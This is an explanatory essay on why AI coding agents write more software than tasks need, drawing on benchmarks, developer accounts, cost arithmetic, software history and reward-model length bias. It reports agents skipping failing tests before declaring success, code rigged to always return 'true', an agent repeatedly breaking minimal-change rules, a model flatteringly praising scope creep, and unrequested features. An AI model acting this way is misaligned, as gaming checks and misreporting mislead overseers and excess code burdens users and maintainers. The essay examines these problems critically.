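# Why AI coding agents produce more software than a task needs, and what could restrain them

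## What counts as more software than a task needs, and what back-pressure is

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs code in a loop until it judges a task done. Agents have made code easy to write, and they often deliver more than anyone asked for, such as extra checks, files or features, and occasionally an entire application where a few lines would do. Excess here means any software beyond what the task needs.

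Suppose someone who runs a small website has a folder of log files, the dated text records that a server keeps of each visit, and asks an agent for weekly totals. A script of perhaps twenty lines could read the files, count the visits by week and print the result. The agent instead builds a web application with a database to hold the visits, a login page, and a container set-up (configuration files that package the application so that it runs the same way on any machine). The totals are correct, but she didn't need the database, login page or container set-up to get them.

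The application as a whole is an unneeded product. Even if its code is tidy and every line does something, trimming lines would never turn it into the script. The login page alone is a smaller problem, called unrequested behaviour, in which the software does something nobody asked for. A sensible script can also have unrequested behaviour, such as a rule that silently skips any log entry with a malformed date. That rule is worse than the login page because it changes the totals.

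Now suppose the script already exists, its weeks start on Sunday, and she wants them to start on Monday. A patch is a set of changed lines proposed for existing code, and here a one-line patch would be enough. If the agent also renames the variables, restructures the date handling and reformats the file, the patch is oversized, even if the script behaves exactly as it would with the one-line patch. Whoever reviews the patch has to read all the extra changes too.

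Oversized patches often add behaviour that nobody requested. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined pieces of agent-written code that could be removed from a patch without making its tests fail. Of the pieces probed further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or hiding an error on inputs close to the tested ones. The other 11% were inert guards and duplicate checks. Counting lines can't distinguish between these two kinds of surplus code.

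### From a request to a release

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model sends it the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool request, the program runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. A single user request can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool.

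Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes much the same cycle for the company's own agent, Claude Code: gather context, act, check the work, and repeat if necessary. The agent stops when the model "judges it has completed the task" or needs more context. Checking here mostly means running things, such as tests or the finished page in a browser, which exposes software that fails. The web application would pass any check on the weekly totals that the short script would pass, so nothing in the basic loop sends the agent back to delete the database. Claude Code also has a mode in which a separate model checks a goal the user has set and returns the agent to work whenever it tries to stop too soon. This guards against too little work, but it restrains size only if the user included size in the goal.

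The agent's code can then go through the same stages as a person's code, which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes. A developer records related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which anyone on the project can later reverse. Commits collect on a branch, a parallel version of the code where one person can work without disturbing the rest. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a patch submitted for others to review before it joins the main code. Reviewers read it, perhaps ask for changes, and merge it. From time to time the team packages the merged code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

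Upkeep comes after that, meaning all the later work of fixing, updating, securing and understanding the code. AI has not reduced the work of writing, review and upkeep equally. The website owner will probably skip most of the pipeline, since she has no colleagues to review anything. Only she could object to the database, and she may not know enough to do so.

### Four standards of need

All of this depends on what "needed" means. Code might count as needed if the tests fail without it, if a developer's own patch contained it, if a reviewer would accept it, or if anybody uses it later, and these criteria often give different results.

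Tests are the easiest standard to apply. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, pairs each issue with a developer's patch and two sets of tests. One set fails until the issue is fixed, and the other passed before the fix and should still pass after it. Goel and colleagues use such tests to measure how much of a patch is needed. They split a finished patch into blocks of adjoining changed lines, revert one block, and rerun the tests. The block counts as needed if a test now fails.

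When they applied this to the developers' own patches, 33% of the blocks of code came out as unneeded. It is hard to believe that experienced maintainers waste a third of what they write. More likely the tests miss a good deal of what the code is for, and indeed the figure fell to 3% under a stronger check, which also ran extra inputs through the code with and without each block. (The stronger check uses the developer's patch as its reference, so it partly grades developers' code against itself, and some of the drop is probably built in.)

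Removing blocks one at a time can also count unneeded code as needed. Suppose one block of a patch to the log script stores the totals in a database and another block reads them back. Reverting either block alone loses the totals, so each counts as needed, even though reverting both would restore the old script, which works fine. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a patch may contain a group of blocks that can be removed together even when no single block can be removed alone.

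Tests can also cover more than the task did. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, and in 18.8% of them the tests checked for functionality that the task description didn't mention. One task came from a pull request that repaired three separate faults in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covered only one fault but the tests covered all three, so models often failed despite making the described repair correctly. The other two repairs count as needed code if the standard is passing the tests, but as excess if it is the task's scope, meaning what the task covers and by implication leaves out. The auditors chose tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, so the share across the whole benchmark may well be lower.

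Tests that check too little are also a problem. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, this was the fault human reviewers picked most often for 9.4% of the tasks. An incomplete fix can pass such tests, and code the user requested can look removable because the tests still pass without it.

The developer's own patch is another possible measure of what a task needs, since the task can hardly have required code that the developer managed without. But developers also include changes that don't fix the problem. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. They estimate that only 17% to 32% of the changes altered the source code to fix the bug. Much of the rest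 was tests and documentation. In production code alone, the part that runs when people use the software, the share is 66% to 87%.

So "twice as long as the developer's patch" means little unless the reader knows whether the count includes tests. On 14.3% of the lines in production files, fewer than three of the four labellers agreed on a label, mostly because they differed over whether a change was part of the fix or unrelated to it. If researchers can't always agree on that when they look at a finished repair, we also can't expect an exact figure for excess.

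A reviewer can consider things that no test covers, such as what the database is for. Reviewers' verdicts can differ a lot from test results. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the agent patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. But a maintainer may decline a patch because it is wrong or ignores the project's conventions, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often agents write more than a task needs. Reviewers also judge differently from one another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on the human side of coding agents, that experienced developers like to inspect the details of the code, while novices rely on plain-language explanations and what they can see working. A novice might therefore judge a web application favourably because it looks good.

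Later use is the slowest standard to apply, and it is the basis of an old programmers' rule, "You aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI. The rule goes back to an exchange that Beck recounts in *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*. A colleague wanted to build a complicated version of something at once because the project would need it in three weeks, and Beck kept repeating the phrase until the colleague walked away. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, applies the rule to any capability that programmers add for a presumed future need, but exempts tests and the restructuring that keeps code easy to change.

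Fowler also cites an analysis at Microsoft in which only a third of carefully planned features improved the measures they were meant to improve. By that standard most of the features were excess, although people had requested, reviewed and shipped them. Demirer and colleagues measure use more crudely, through ratings and downloads in app marketplaces, and they note that a new application with few users may be poor or may not have found its audience yet. Such counts would badly understate the value of the log script, which would be exactly what she needed even though it would have no downloads and only one user, once a week.

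A longer patch is sometimes better. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in code that agents had patched and checked which tests caught them. The tests that the agents had added caught 68% of the bugs, including some that the benchmark's tests missed. The existing tests in the same files caught 46%, and the benchmark's tests caught 77%. A measure that counts every added line as over-editing (changing more of the existing code than the task requires) would give agents a worse score for adding tests.

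Wang and colleagues are less keen on agent-written tests. They argue that when one agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check whether both match the intent. The two findings are compatible. An agent that wrongly assumes the week starts on Sunday will likely write a test that checks for a Sunday start. That test won't reveal the misunderstanding, but it would still catch a later change that broke the added code.

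### Back-pressure

Back-pressure is a signal from a later stage of work that makes an earlier stage slow down, shrink its output or stop. According to Tacnode's *What Is Backpressure?*, engineers borrowed the term from fluid dynamics, where resistance further down a pipe pushes back on the flow coming in. Altera's *Backpressure Definition* describes the version in computer hardware, where a receiving component signals the sender to stop, typically when the receiver's queue is full. *The Reactive Manifesto*, a statement of design principles for software under heavy load, applies the same idea to whole systems. A component that can't keep up should get the components upstream to reduce the load, rather than collapse or drop work at random.

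If an agent opens 12 pull requests a day and a reviewer clears 8, the backlog grows by 4 a day and reaches 40 after ten working days. If the reviewer takes them in order, a request opened that evening will wait a full working week. The agent receives no information about the backlog and opens another 12 the next morning.

With a limit of 20 open requests, the backlog fills at the end of the fifth day, and from then on the agent can open a request only when the reviewer has cleared one. The agent's output drops from 12 requests a day to 8, and no request waits much more than two and a half days. For any chain of stages, arc42's *Backpressure propagation* recommends limiting every queue and treating a full queue as a signal, not a failure.

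However, this limit counts only requests, so an agent that packs three changes into each one stays within it while tripling what the reviewer has to read. The limit also wouldn't have kept the website owner from getting a database she didn't need, since that might have arrived as a single pull request when few others were open. Restraining the size of a patch, or the choice of what to build, requires a signal about size or need. Some tools try to send agents such signals, but they are separate from queue limits.

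People who write code by hand get one such signal automatically, from their own effort. Cantrill (2026), in *The peril of laziness lost*, argues that programmers' finite time kept systems simple. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes adding a capability to the program that generates his music playlists. He grew frustrated at how long it was taking and considered giving the job to a coding agent. After more thought, he noticed that he was including a facility he didn't need. Without it, the change took a couple of dozen lines. He writes that an agent might well have finished sooner, but he wonders whether it would have built the same over-complication, and whether he would have shrugged and approved it.

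## What developers report

Fowler noticed his unneeded facility because he was writing the change himself. In *Eager Agents*, the blogger nibzard describes discovering unrequested additions only after an agent had finished. The task was a small contribution to agent-browser, an open-source tool from Vercel that lets AI agents operate a web browser. The tool already worked with three outside providers, and nibzard wanted only to add a fourth, Steel. The agent, which could commit and upload its work without asking, opened a pull request with 10 changed files and 454 added lines. The pull request contained a working connection to Steel, along with tests, documentation, help text, a changelog entry and some helper functions.

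The developer nibzard thought the code was good but needed five more commits to remove files that didn't belong, simplify documentation that the agent had overwritten, and rewrite code that worked but was verbose.

Not all of the extra material was excess. The other three connections started with the bare minimum, and the maintainers added tests and documentation later, so they evidently thought the project needed them at some point. The agent delivered its tests and documentation early and all together, so somebody had to read them at once. The stray files and the overwritten documentation are better examples of excess, but nibzard doesn't say how many of the 454 lines they account for.

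*Agent behavior*, a complaint on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, compares what the agent wrote with what the user thinks it should have written. One request was to add an amount to a line of summary text. An existing loop already computed the totals, so a few lines would have been enough, but the agent wrote more than 50, including a new helper function and a second loop over the same items. Another request concerned a form field that kept showing an old value when it should have been empty. A single check mistook an empty value for a missing one, and two or three lines could have fixed it. The agent left the check alone and added a function of more than 15 lines to set the field separately.

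The user worries at least as much about maintaining these patches as about their excessive size. After the first change, the program calculates the same figure in two places, and someone who later corrects one may not know about the other. The user had also given Cursor written rules to keep changes minimal. According to the complaint, the agent would admit breaking them and then do the same thing on the next task. The user supplied both the line counts and the "right" answers, and the post doesn't include the code.

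Some developers have the opposite complaint, that agents change too little. The academic who wrote *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* used Claude Code and Codex for at least 15 hours a day to build a program that analyses code in a specialised language. The agents kept looking for the smallest patch that would satisfy the current tests, when the author wanted them to reconsider the design. To tell the names of variables from the names of theorems, for instance, they kept adding rules of thumb, one of which treated any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. Small patches can evidently still add up to too much code. The author warns that it is easy to end up with 2,000 lines of Python, most of which duplicate what other code already does.

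Developers sometimes welcome extra behaviour. In July 2026 Simon Willison (2026), who maintains the open-source data tool Datasette, had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 specify and build a simple command-line coding agent. The model also added a way for other Python programs to control the agent, which Willison hadn't asked for but was "delighted to see". A user who didn't need the Python interface would have had extra code to maintain.

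### Whole products

In June 2025 a solo consultant set aside two days to build a small plugin for Obsidian, a note-taking program. The plugin was supposed to summarise journal entries and save the summaries as notes. *Nobody Told Me I Was Building the Wrong Thing* is the consultant's account of the six weeks that followed.

The consultant used a task manager, which turned a description into a list of tasks, and Claude Code, which carried them out. The consultant had written "orchestrator" as a placeholder for something not yet named. The task manager treated it as a requirement, and Claude Code built a system for getting several AI models to agree on an answer, with fallbacks if one failed. The plugin also ended up with an engine for generating recommendations (1,467 lines), an engine for ranking insights (1,035 lines), and code for formatting text in Markdown (1,276 lines), a simple markup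 that Obsidian displays on its own.

The plugin did save summaries to notes, as requested. But when the consultant eventually traced which files used which, they found that 75% of the code was dead, apparently meaning that nothing else in the plugin referred to it. This test is stricter than most in these accounts, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining quarter was needed. By then each fix required changes to three other things, and the consultant discarded the plugin and started again.

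The consultant had worked at Yahoo from 2004 to 2007 and had hated how many estimates and planning meetings each feature required. But somebody in those meetings would have noticed that a project meant to take two days was in its sixth week. Working alone, the consultant got no such warning, and the model's review halfway through praised the project's growing scope.

In *I Built agent-kanban, and AI Helped Me Overbuild It*, Yue Song (2026) describes a shorter episode. Song wanted a kanban board (a display of tasks as cards that move between columns) with four columns and some rules about when an agent could move a card. Two days later, the board had two features nobody needed, comments and an inbox, but it had no way to set up a new project, which every user would have to do.

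The coding agent was not the main cause here. Song had first spent about a day discussing the idea with ChatGPT, which was encouraging throughout, and had then given Codex the resulting design documents, which already went far beyond a first version. An add-on split them into eleven tasks, which took about ten hours, and only then did Song first see the interface. Codex may have built roughly what the documents specified, but that was more than the small tool Song had in mind at the start.

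Often the person keeps asking for more. Krape, who used Claude Code to build an app for tracking transactions, found it "almost addictive" to think of a useful feature and have it ready within minutes. He is happy with the result, which runs on his home network and saves him a subscription. Calling those features excess would be odd, since the only user wanted them. But a feature that takes minutes to get doesn't have to be very useful to seem worth having. At that speed, Fowler's frustration with his playlist program would never have had time to build up.

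Agents can also build simple software when developers insist on it. In *Updating a side project with AI in 275 commits*, Ben Hoyt describes rebuilding a site for wedding gift lists in about ten full days. He likes to keep things simple and knew what he could leave out, so he chose a single program with very few outside libraries, SQLite (a database stored in one file) and a few lines of JavaScript.

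The blogger abbasda, who has led product teams, thinks overbuilding is much older than AI. Engineers often knew that a request didn't justify an app, but building it was easier than telling the person who asked. Now the people who would have made those requests can build the apps themselves. A shared spreadsheet needs no upkeep and the whole team can already use it, but when an app replaces it, someone has to look after a database, a web address, logins and hosting.

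### Teams and maintainers

A developer who overbuilds alone has to clean up the excess, but in a team that work can fall on someone else. In his newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, Gergely Orosz (2026) reports a warning from Dax Raad, who created the open-source coding agent OpenCode. Raad says that agents lower the bar for what a team releases, discourage it from restructuring old code, and don't make it faster overall (*Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*). A commenter in *OpenCode*, an online discussion of the tool, paraphrases him as admitting that his own team shipped prototype features that probably weren't worth shipping. Since Raad makes a coding agent, he has little reason to exaggerate such problems.

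Raad made a related point on Orosz's podcast, according to the summary in *Link* (sahilds1, 2026). He has hired people who were among the few at their previous companies who still cared about quality, and who were overwhelmed by colleagues' AI-written pull requests. He blames those companies' engineering leaders, most of whom, he says, don't notice the problem. But he accepts longer code when he thinks the extra structure keeps agents on track. For that reason, he has gone back to some wordy design patterns that programmers had abandoned because they were tedious to type, and he would consider the added lines an improvement.

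Orosz also reports that the chief technology officer of Sentry, an error-tracking company, thinks AI removes the barrier to starting a project but produces bloated code that is hard to maintain and slows later development. In *Three struggles with AI coding agents*, Justin Jackson says many teams have told him they struggle with how easy it is to add features. An engineer in London told Fortune (2026) that much of what a company had built with AI broke often and "ended up being more of a burden". Engineers who spoke to Fortune blamed this partly on companies giving senior engineers' work to junior or less technical staff.

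Performance reviews can give engineers a reason to generate more code, even when code reviewers' backlogs might be a reason to slow down. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that performance reviews there now consider how many tokens (units of text that AI models process) each engineer uses. Low usage counts against an engineer who already seems to have had little impact.

Maintainers of open-source projects don't choose who sends them work. GitHub (2026), which hosts many of these projects, says that people can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as much effort as before. It adds that most contributors mean well. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang (2026) notes that maintainers often can't tell whether a stranger is worth their time over the long term, and that some projects now refuse all outside contributions.

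*GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, by Julien Danjou, reports an estimate by Xavier Portilla Edo, who works on the open-source project Genkit, that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. This is one maintainer's estimate, and like other rejection rates, it doesn't separate excess code from other reasons for rejection. For example, Telerik reports that in February 2026 an autonomous agent submitted a change to speed up matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, with supporting measurements. The maintainers closed the request because their guidelines require contributors to be human.

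Agents also pad the issues that users file to report faults or request features. Armin Ronacher, who works on an open-source coding agent called Pi, complained in May 2026 about issues that bury a real observation under machine-written text. In the complaint, which Willison quotes, the additions include guesses at the cause, proposed designs and lists of errors that may not matter. Ronacher would rather have the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error. Reading the extra text takes up maintainers' scarce time, as reviewing an oversized patch does.

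Over time, complaints about the volume of AI-written reports have become separate from complaints about their quality. Willison (2025) recorded a May 2025 statement by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, that his project had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. A year later, SQLite's forum was receiving so many AI-written bug reports that the project created a separate forum for them. According to Willison, their quality varied, but SQLite's lead developer was resolving them with a flurry of code changes. At least some of the reports must have been correct, but the developers still had to work through all of them.

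By November 2026 Stenberg was writing about whole copies of his project, curl. Agents had converted its 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. The conversion took about three weeks, during which curl itself received more than 200 bug fixes that none of the copies have. In a passage that Willison quotes, Stenberg asks whether the copies will keep up. Each copy needs somebody to carry over new fixes every month. This upkeep matters more here than the difference in length, because lines of C and Rust aren't directly comparable and the safer language may be worth having.

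### Developers who don't mind more code

The founder of the learning site iximiuz Labs writes on the iximiuz blog about a codebase that took three years to reach about 100,000 lines and then grew to about 150,000 in a month, around 18 times the earlier average pace. AI wrote most of the new code. The founder, who has programmed professionally for more than 15 years, insists that "none of this code is slop".

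The author usually ran one agent at a time and proofread every change. For a new profile page and the dashboard behind it, Claude Code first produced about 2,000 lines that worked but had roughly a dozen problems, including a security hole and failing tests that the agent had skipped before declaring success. The author described all the problems in one long prompt, but the result fixed almost none of them, so the author reverted everything and went through them one at a time. The job took two days, compared with an estimated week by hand.

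So the claim that none of it is slop applies to the code that remained after this treatment. The author also found that Claude Code, despite instructions to avoid duplication, did a lot of copying and pasting where it could have reused existing parts, a problem similar to the one the Cursor user reported. Careful proofreading can show that code is sound, but not that anybody needs the feature. The author doesn't say how many of the 50,000 lines were tests.

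In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu is comfortable releasing more agent-written code than anyone could read, provided the testing is good enough. He bases this on his ten years at Centaur, a chip designer that had no routine code review. About 1,000 machines there constantly generated and ran tests, mostly random ones, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu warns that whatever the tests don't constrain will quickly degrade. This includes the size of the code, unless someone writes a test for it.

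Willison gives a different reason to relax, which is that people can throw away code that took little effort to produce. His example is home automation. Programmers could always work out how a household device communicates and write software to control it, but few wanted to commit to years of repairs when the manufacturer might change the device at any time. With an agent, both the first version and a replacement take little effort, so the prospect of upkeep deters people much less. Willison once had Claude Code build a system that nobody would need to maintain after it had served its purpose. It used several devices around a room full of unpacked boxes to locate something that had started beeping.

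Companies have begun to reason similarly about much larger programs. Someone at a medium-sized technology company told Willison that agents had just rewritten its separate iPhone and Android apps on a shared foundation, React Native, and that the company could convert them back if that proved to be a mistake. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, announced the reverse move in September 2026, from React Native to two separate codebases. It acknowledged that building and maintaining both still has a cost, but agents now do enough of the work that the cost no longer decides the matter. Shopify is knowingly accepting duplicate code to get better apps, so by its own standard the second codebase isn't excess.

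The argument works best when the software has one user and a short life, and when that user hasn't spent much time on it. The consultant who built the Obsidian plugin did throw it away, but only after spending six weeks on it. Willison wrote in February 2026 that new code costs almost nothing while good code remains much more expensive, and his definition of good code includes YAGNI. *Agentic Engineering*, another developer's account, reports that agents inflated code most visibly in throwaway projects, where the author had let them work unsupervised. That does no harm if the project is actually thrown away.

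In October 2026 Willison asked Claude Code for an extension that would let SQLite answer queries in SPARQL, a language for searching networks of linked facts. The agent worked for more than 12 hours and built what he had asked for. But he says that reviewing the code isn't remotely feasible and that even following the documentation would take a lot of work. He isn't sure what to do with the extension. If he never uses it, all of it will have been unnecessary, even though the agent didn't go beyond his request.

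### From anecdotes to frequencies

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out for a company called Undo. The survey's main finding is that agents have sped up the writing of code and moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo has an obvious interest in that finding because it sells debugging tools, which record a running program so that engineers can replay it and find the fault (Nicole Deslandes, *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried*, 2026).

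Developers who say that the bottleneck has moved away from writing code may be right, but their answer is little evidence of excess code. Suppose a project used to take ten days, four for writing code and six for everything else, and an agent cuts the writing to one day. Everything else now takes six days out of seven, or 86% of the time instead of 60%, even if the agent wrote the same code the developers would have written. Measuring excess would require asking developers how often they delete working code that they never requested.

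The individual accounts are better evidence that the problem exists. The Cursor user, the academic and the founder of iximiuz Labs worked on unrelated software, and all three describe agents writing new code for something that existing code already did, so it is unlikely that they all imagined it. But people rarely post about an agent that changed only the one line they asked it to change. The Cursor user's examples come from a single session, and the user doesn't say how many other requests the agent handled well. Three bad answers would be a nuisance in a session of two hundred requests, but would make the tool nearly useless for small repairs in a session of five.

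Even a reliable rate would need a human baseline for comparison. Human programmers overbuild too, if abbasda is right about why engineers agreed to so many needless apps. Only nibzard had anything close to a baseline, in the three earlier connections to agent-browser, and the maintainers later added tests and documentation to those. Several of these accounts also date from 2025 or early 2026 and involve models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced.

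## Why cheap code could lead to excess: costs, training and pricing

Code takes work to write, review and maintain, and coding agents have reduced the work of writing it much more than the other two. That alone could produce excess code, even if agents built only what people asked for.

### A feature worth $500

Suppose a company is considering an optional feature that needs 200 lines of code and would be worth $500 to it (all figures here are invented). Writing the code by hand costs $5 a line, review costs $1 a line, and upkeep costs $1 a line each year for three years. The writing alone would cost $1,000, so even a manager who ignores review and upkeep will turn the feature down. That is the right decision, since the full cost would be $1,800.

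An agent can write the same code for $0.05 a line, or $10 in total. The manager now compares that $10 with the feature's $500 value and approves it. But reviewing and maintaining the 200 lines costs another $800, so the company spends $810 on a feature worth $500. Nobody counted those costs before either, but the higher price of writing the code was enough to make the manager reject the feature.

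But agents can review and maintain code too. If they cut the combined cost of review and upkeep from $4 a line to $1, the full cost is $210 and the feature is well worth having.

| | Written by hand | Agent writes | Agent also cuts review and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1,000 | $10 | $10 |
| Review and three years' upkeep | $800 | $800 | $200 |
| Full cost | $1,800 | $810 | $210 |
| Gain or loss on a $500 feature | −$1,300 | −$310 | +$290 |

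Smaller savings would be enough for the feature to break even. The combined cost of review and upkeep would need to fall by about 39%, to $2.45 a line.

Counting only the cost of writing code was a mistake before agents, too. A manager who does this approves every feature worth more than the writing costs, and loses money on those worth less than the full cost. Those are the features worth between $1,000 and $1,800 when code is written by hand, and between $10 and $810 when an agent writes it. Both ranges are $800 wide, so cheaper writing leads to more mistakes only if people have more ideas for features in the lower range. They probably do, because small conveniences are easier to think of than features worth over a thousand dollars, but that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A feature worth $1,200, which would have lost money if written by hand, is worth building with an agent.

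Some evidence supports the reply. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (Pike, 2026) describes a start-up where agents automatically fixed style warnings, conflicts between people's changes, and outdated third-party libraries. The two founders also automated the mechanical parts of review, and one of them was shipping 30 pull requests in a day. Then they found they were spending $10,000 a week on agents, which Pike says would pay for a pretty good engineer. So agents can take over a good deal of upkeep, but that work costs money too. Pike doesn't separate the cost of upkeep from the cost of new features, so we can't tell from his figures whether $1 a line is realistic. Some upkeep also consists of people understanding the code, and human attention may be the bottleneck that agents relieve least.

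### Older versions of the argument

Programmers made the cost argument long before agents existed. In 1980, M. M. Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied how IBM developed software, wrote that people should judge a program by its costs over its whole life. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog post about his paper, explains that he expected managers to do otherwise, because they can see a short-term benefit but nobody can say precisely what the long-term penalty will be. He thought top management would have to insist on the longer view.

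Lehman reported that maintenance took 70% of US software spending in 1977, a figure the blogger andygauge cites. In the example, upkeep is only a third of the cost of the handwritten feature, so the invented numbers may be too optimistic. However, Lehman counted every change after a program's first version as maintenance, including new features, so his figure covers much more than upkeep does here.

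In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, asks what restrains a designer's enthusiasm. He compares the designer of a computer system with the architect of a building, who gets bids from contractors and shrinks the design if the bids exceed the budget. When an agent writes the code, the bid for that work is always low, so the designer has little reason to cut anything.

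Brooks is better known for describing the second-system effect. Designers keep their first system spare because they know they don't know what they are doing. They save their ideas for embellishments and put them all into the second. The IBM 709, a computer that followed the successful 704, had so many operations that people regularly used only about half of them. OS/360 was a second system for most of its designers, and it permanently set aside 26 bytes of memory to process 31 December in leap years, a task Brooks thought the operator could have handled.

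OS/360 was expensive to write, so high costs don't prevent excess by themselves. Brooks's remedy was to decide in advance the most bytes of memory and microseconds of running time that each small function was worth. He chose those units because memory and computing time were scarce. The equivalent for the 200-line feature would be a $500 limit on the combined cost of writing, review and upkeep.

By the 1990s memory was much cheaper. Niklaus Wirth, in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), complained that text editors now needed 100 times the 8,000 bytes that had once been enough, although they still just inserted, deleted and moved text. He thought people put up with this because hardware kept improving and because customers had trouble telling essential features from optional ones. Vendors added almost anything users wanted, and every customer paid for all of it while using very little. Much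 as in the example of the $500 feature, one resource became cheap and stopped limiting the size of programs, but the added complexity still burdened people.

Wirth believed that programmers could avoid this. He and a colleague wrote Oberon, a complete operating system, in three years, and its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. The industry didn't follow their example. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), written in Wirth's memory, criticizes 350-megabyte packages for drawing graphs and simple products that import 1,600 outside components. Importing a component, like using an agent, lets programmers get code without writing it, and they were doing it on a huge scale before agents wrote much code.

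Lehman thought that a program's growth also tends to slow itself down. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* sets out his eight laws of how programs change, drawn largely from the release history of OS/360. A program in real use must keep growing to satisfy its users, and it becomes more complex unless somebody works to reduce the complexity. Growth slows either way, because complexity makes each change harder or reducing it takes effort away from new features. *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) adds that everyone involved has to maintain their mastery of the system, and that excessive growth diminishes that mastery.

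OS/360 grew fairly smoothly for about 20 releases, then grew erratically and split into two successors. Lehman and colleagues suggest that it had grown too fast. If they are right, a team that no longer understands its program eventually has to slow down, which limits how much it adds. An agent could weaken this limit by adding features to code that nobody on the team understands.

The evidence for the laws is thin. Lehman's early work studied about five systems, with about twenty data points at best, and he says he never derived the laws from statistical models. One of the laws also complicates the case for leaving features out, because when a team drops a feature to save money, users have to do that work themselves and eventually ask for the feature again.

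### Laziness and pruning

Larry Wall, who designed the programming language Perl, counted laziness among a programmer's virtues. He meant a willingness to make a "great effort to reduce overall energy expenditure", according to the definition that Virtuous Code's *The Three Virtues* reproduces. A lazy programmer in this sense writes tools that save work later. Fowler's impatience with his playlist program was a more modest example of this laziness.

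In *The peril of laziness lost*, Cantrill argues that programmers keep systems simple because their time is limited. He says language models lack this kind of laziness because work takes them no effort and they have no time of their own to protect. His example is Garry Tan, an investor who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with AI. At that rate, Tan would need less than two days to match the roughly 60,000 lines of DTrace, a well-known tool Cantrill helped create for examining running systems.

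An engineer called Gregorein examined the website Tan was building. A single page loaded several sets of testing code, a sample application, a text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file. Some of this is carelessness that also happens without AI, but few programmers would write a text editor by hand and then forget it was there.

Wirth and Cantrill are talking about different kinds of limited time. Wirth calls time pressure probably the foremost cause of bulky software, since simplifying a design takes long thought and programmers facing a deadline add something quickly instead. Cantrill is talking about the years programmers expect to spend maintaining a program, which give them a reason to keep it small. An agent could relieve the deadline and leave programmers more time to simplify, if they choose to use it that way, and Cantrill himself wants to use models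 to clean up old code.

In *AI Expansion vs Software Pruning*, Adam Wespiser describes using an AI model to build a system that takes in and converts data. Fixes broke features that had worked, some tests passed only because the code always returned "true", and dead code and out-of-date notes piled up. He concludes that models expand software, while engineering is largely a matter of pruning it.

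Wespiser points out that AI makes code easy to add without making it as easy to remove. To delete the $500 feature safely, someone has to check that no customer and no other part of the program depends on it, which can take longer than the agent took to write the feature. So the company may keep it even after realizing it was a mistake. Wespiser's evidence is his own experience, though, which doesn't separate the effect of cheap code from any tendency of the model to write too much.

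### Training that rewards length

Such a tendency could come from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores higher. If the reward model has learned to give longer answers higher scores, the first model will learn to write longer answers.

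Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this with small models on general questions, technical questions from the StackExchange sites, and dialogue. Training more than doubled the average length of answers to general questions, from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained for general questions, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

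Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest score to answers near a chosen target. On general questions, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. AI models judged these comparisons in place of humans, and they may also favour longer answers. Singhal and colleagues mostly blamed the reward models, whose scores rose strongly with length although the human preferences favoured it only slightly.

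None of these tasks asked for a working program. The technical questions came closest, and length mattered least for them, perhaps because the answers were already near the maximum length when training began. A wordy 250-token answer is also very different from a web application with a database.

Developers train many reasoning models differently, by checking final answers automatically. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward $R_i$, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group:

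$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

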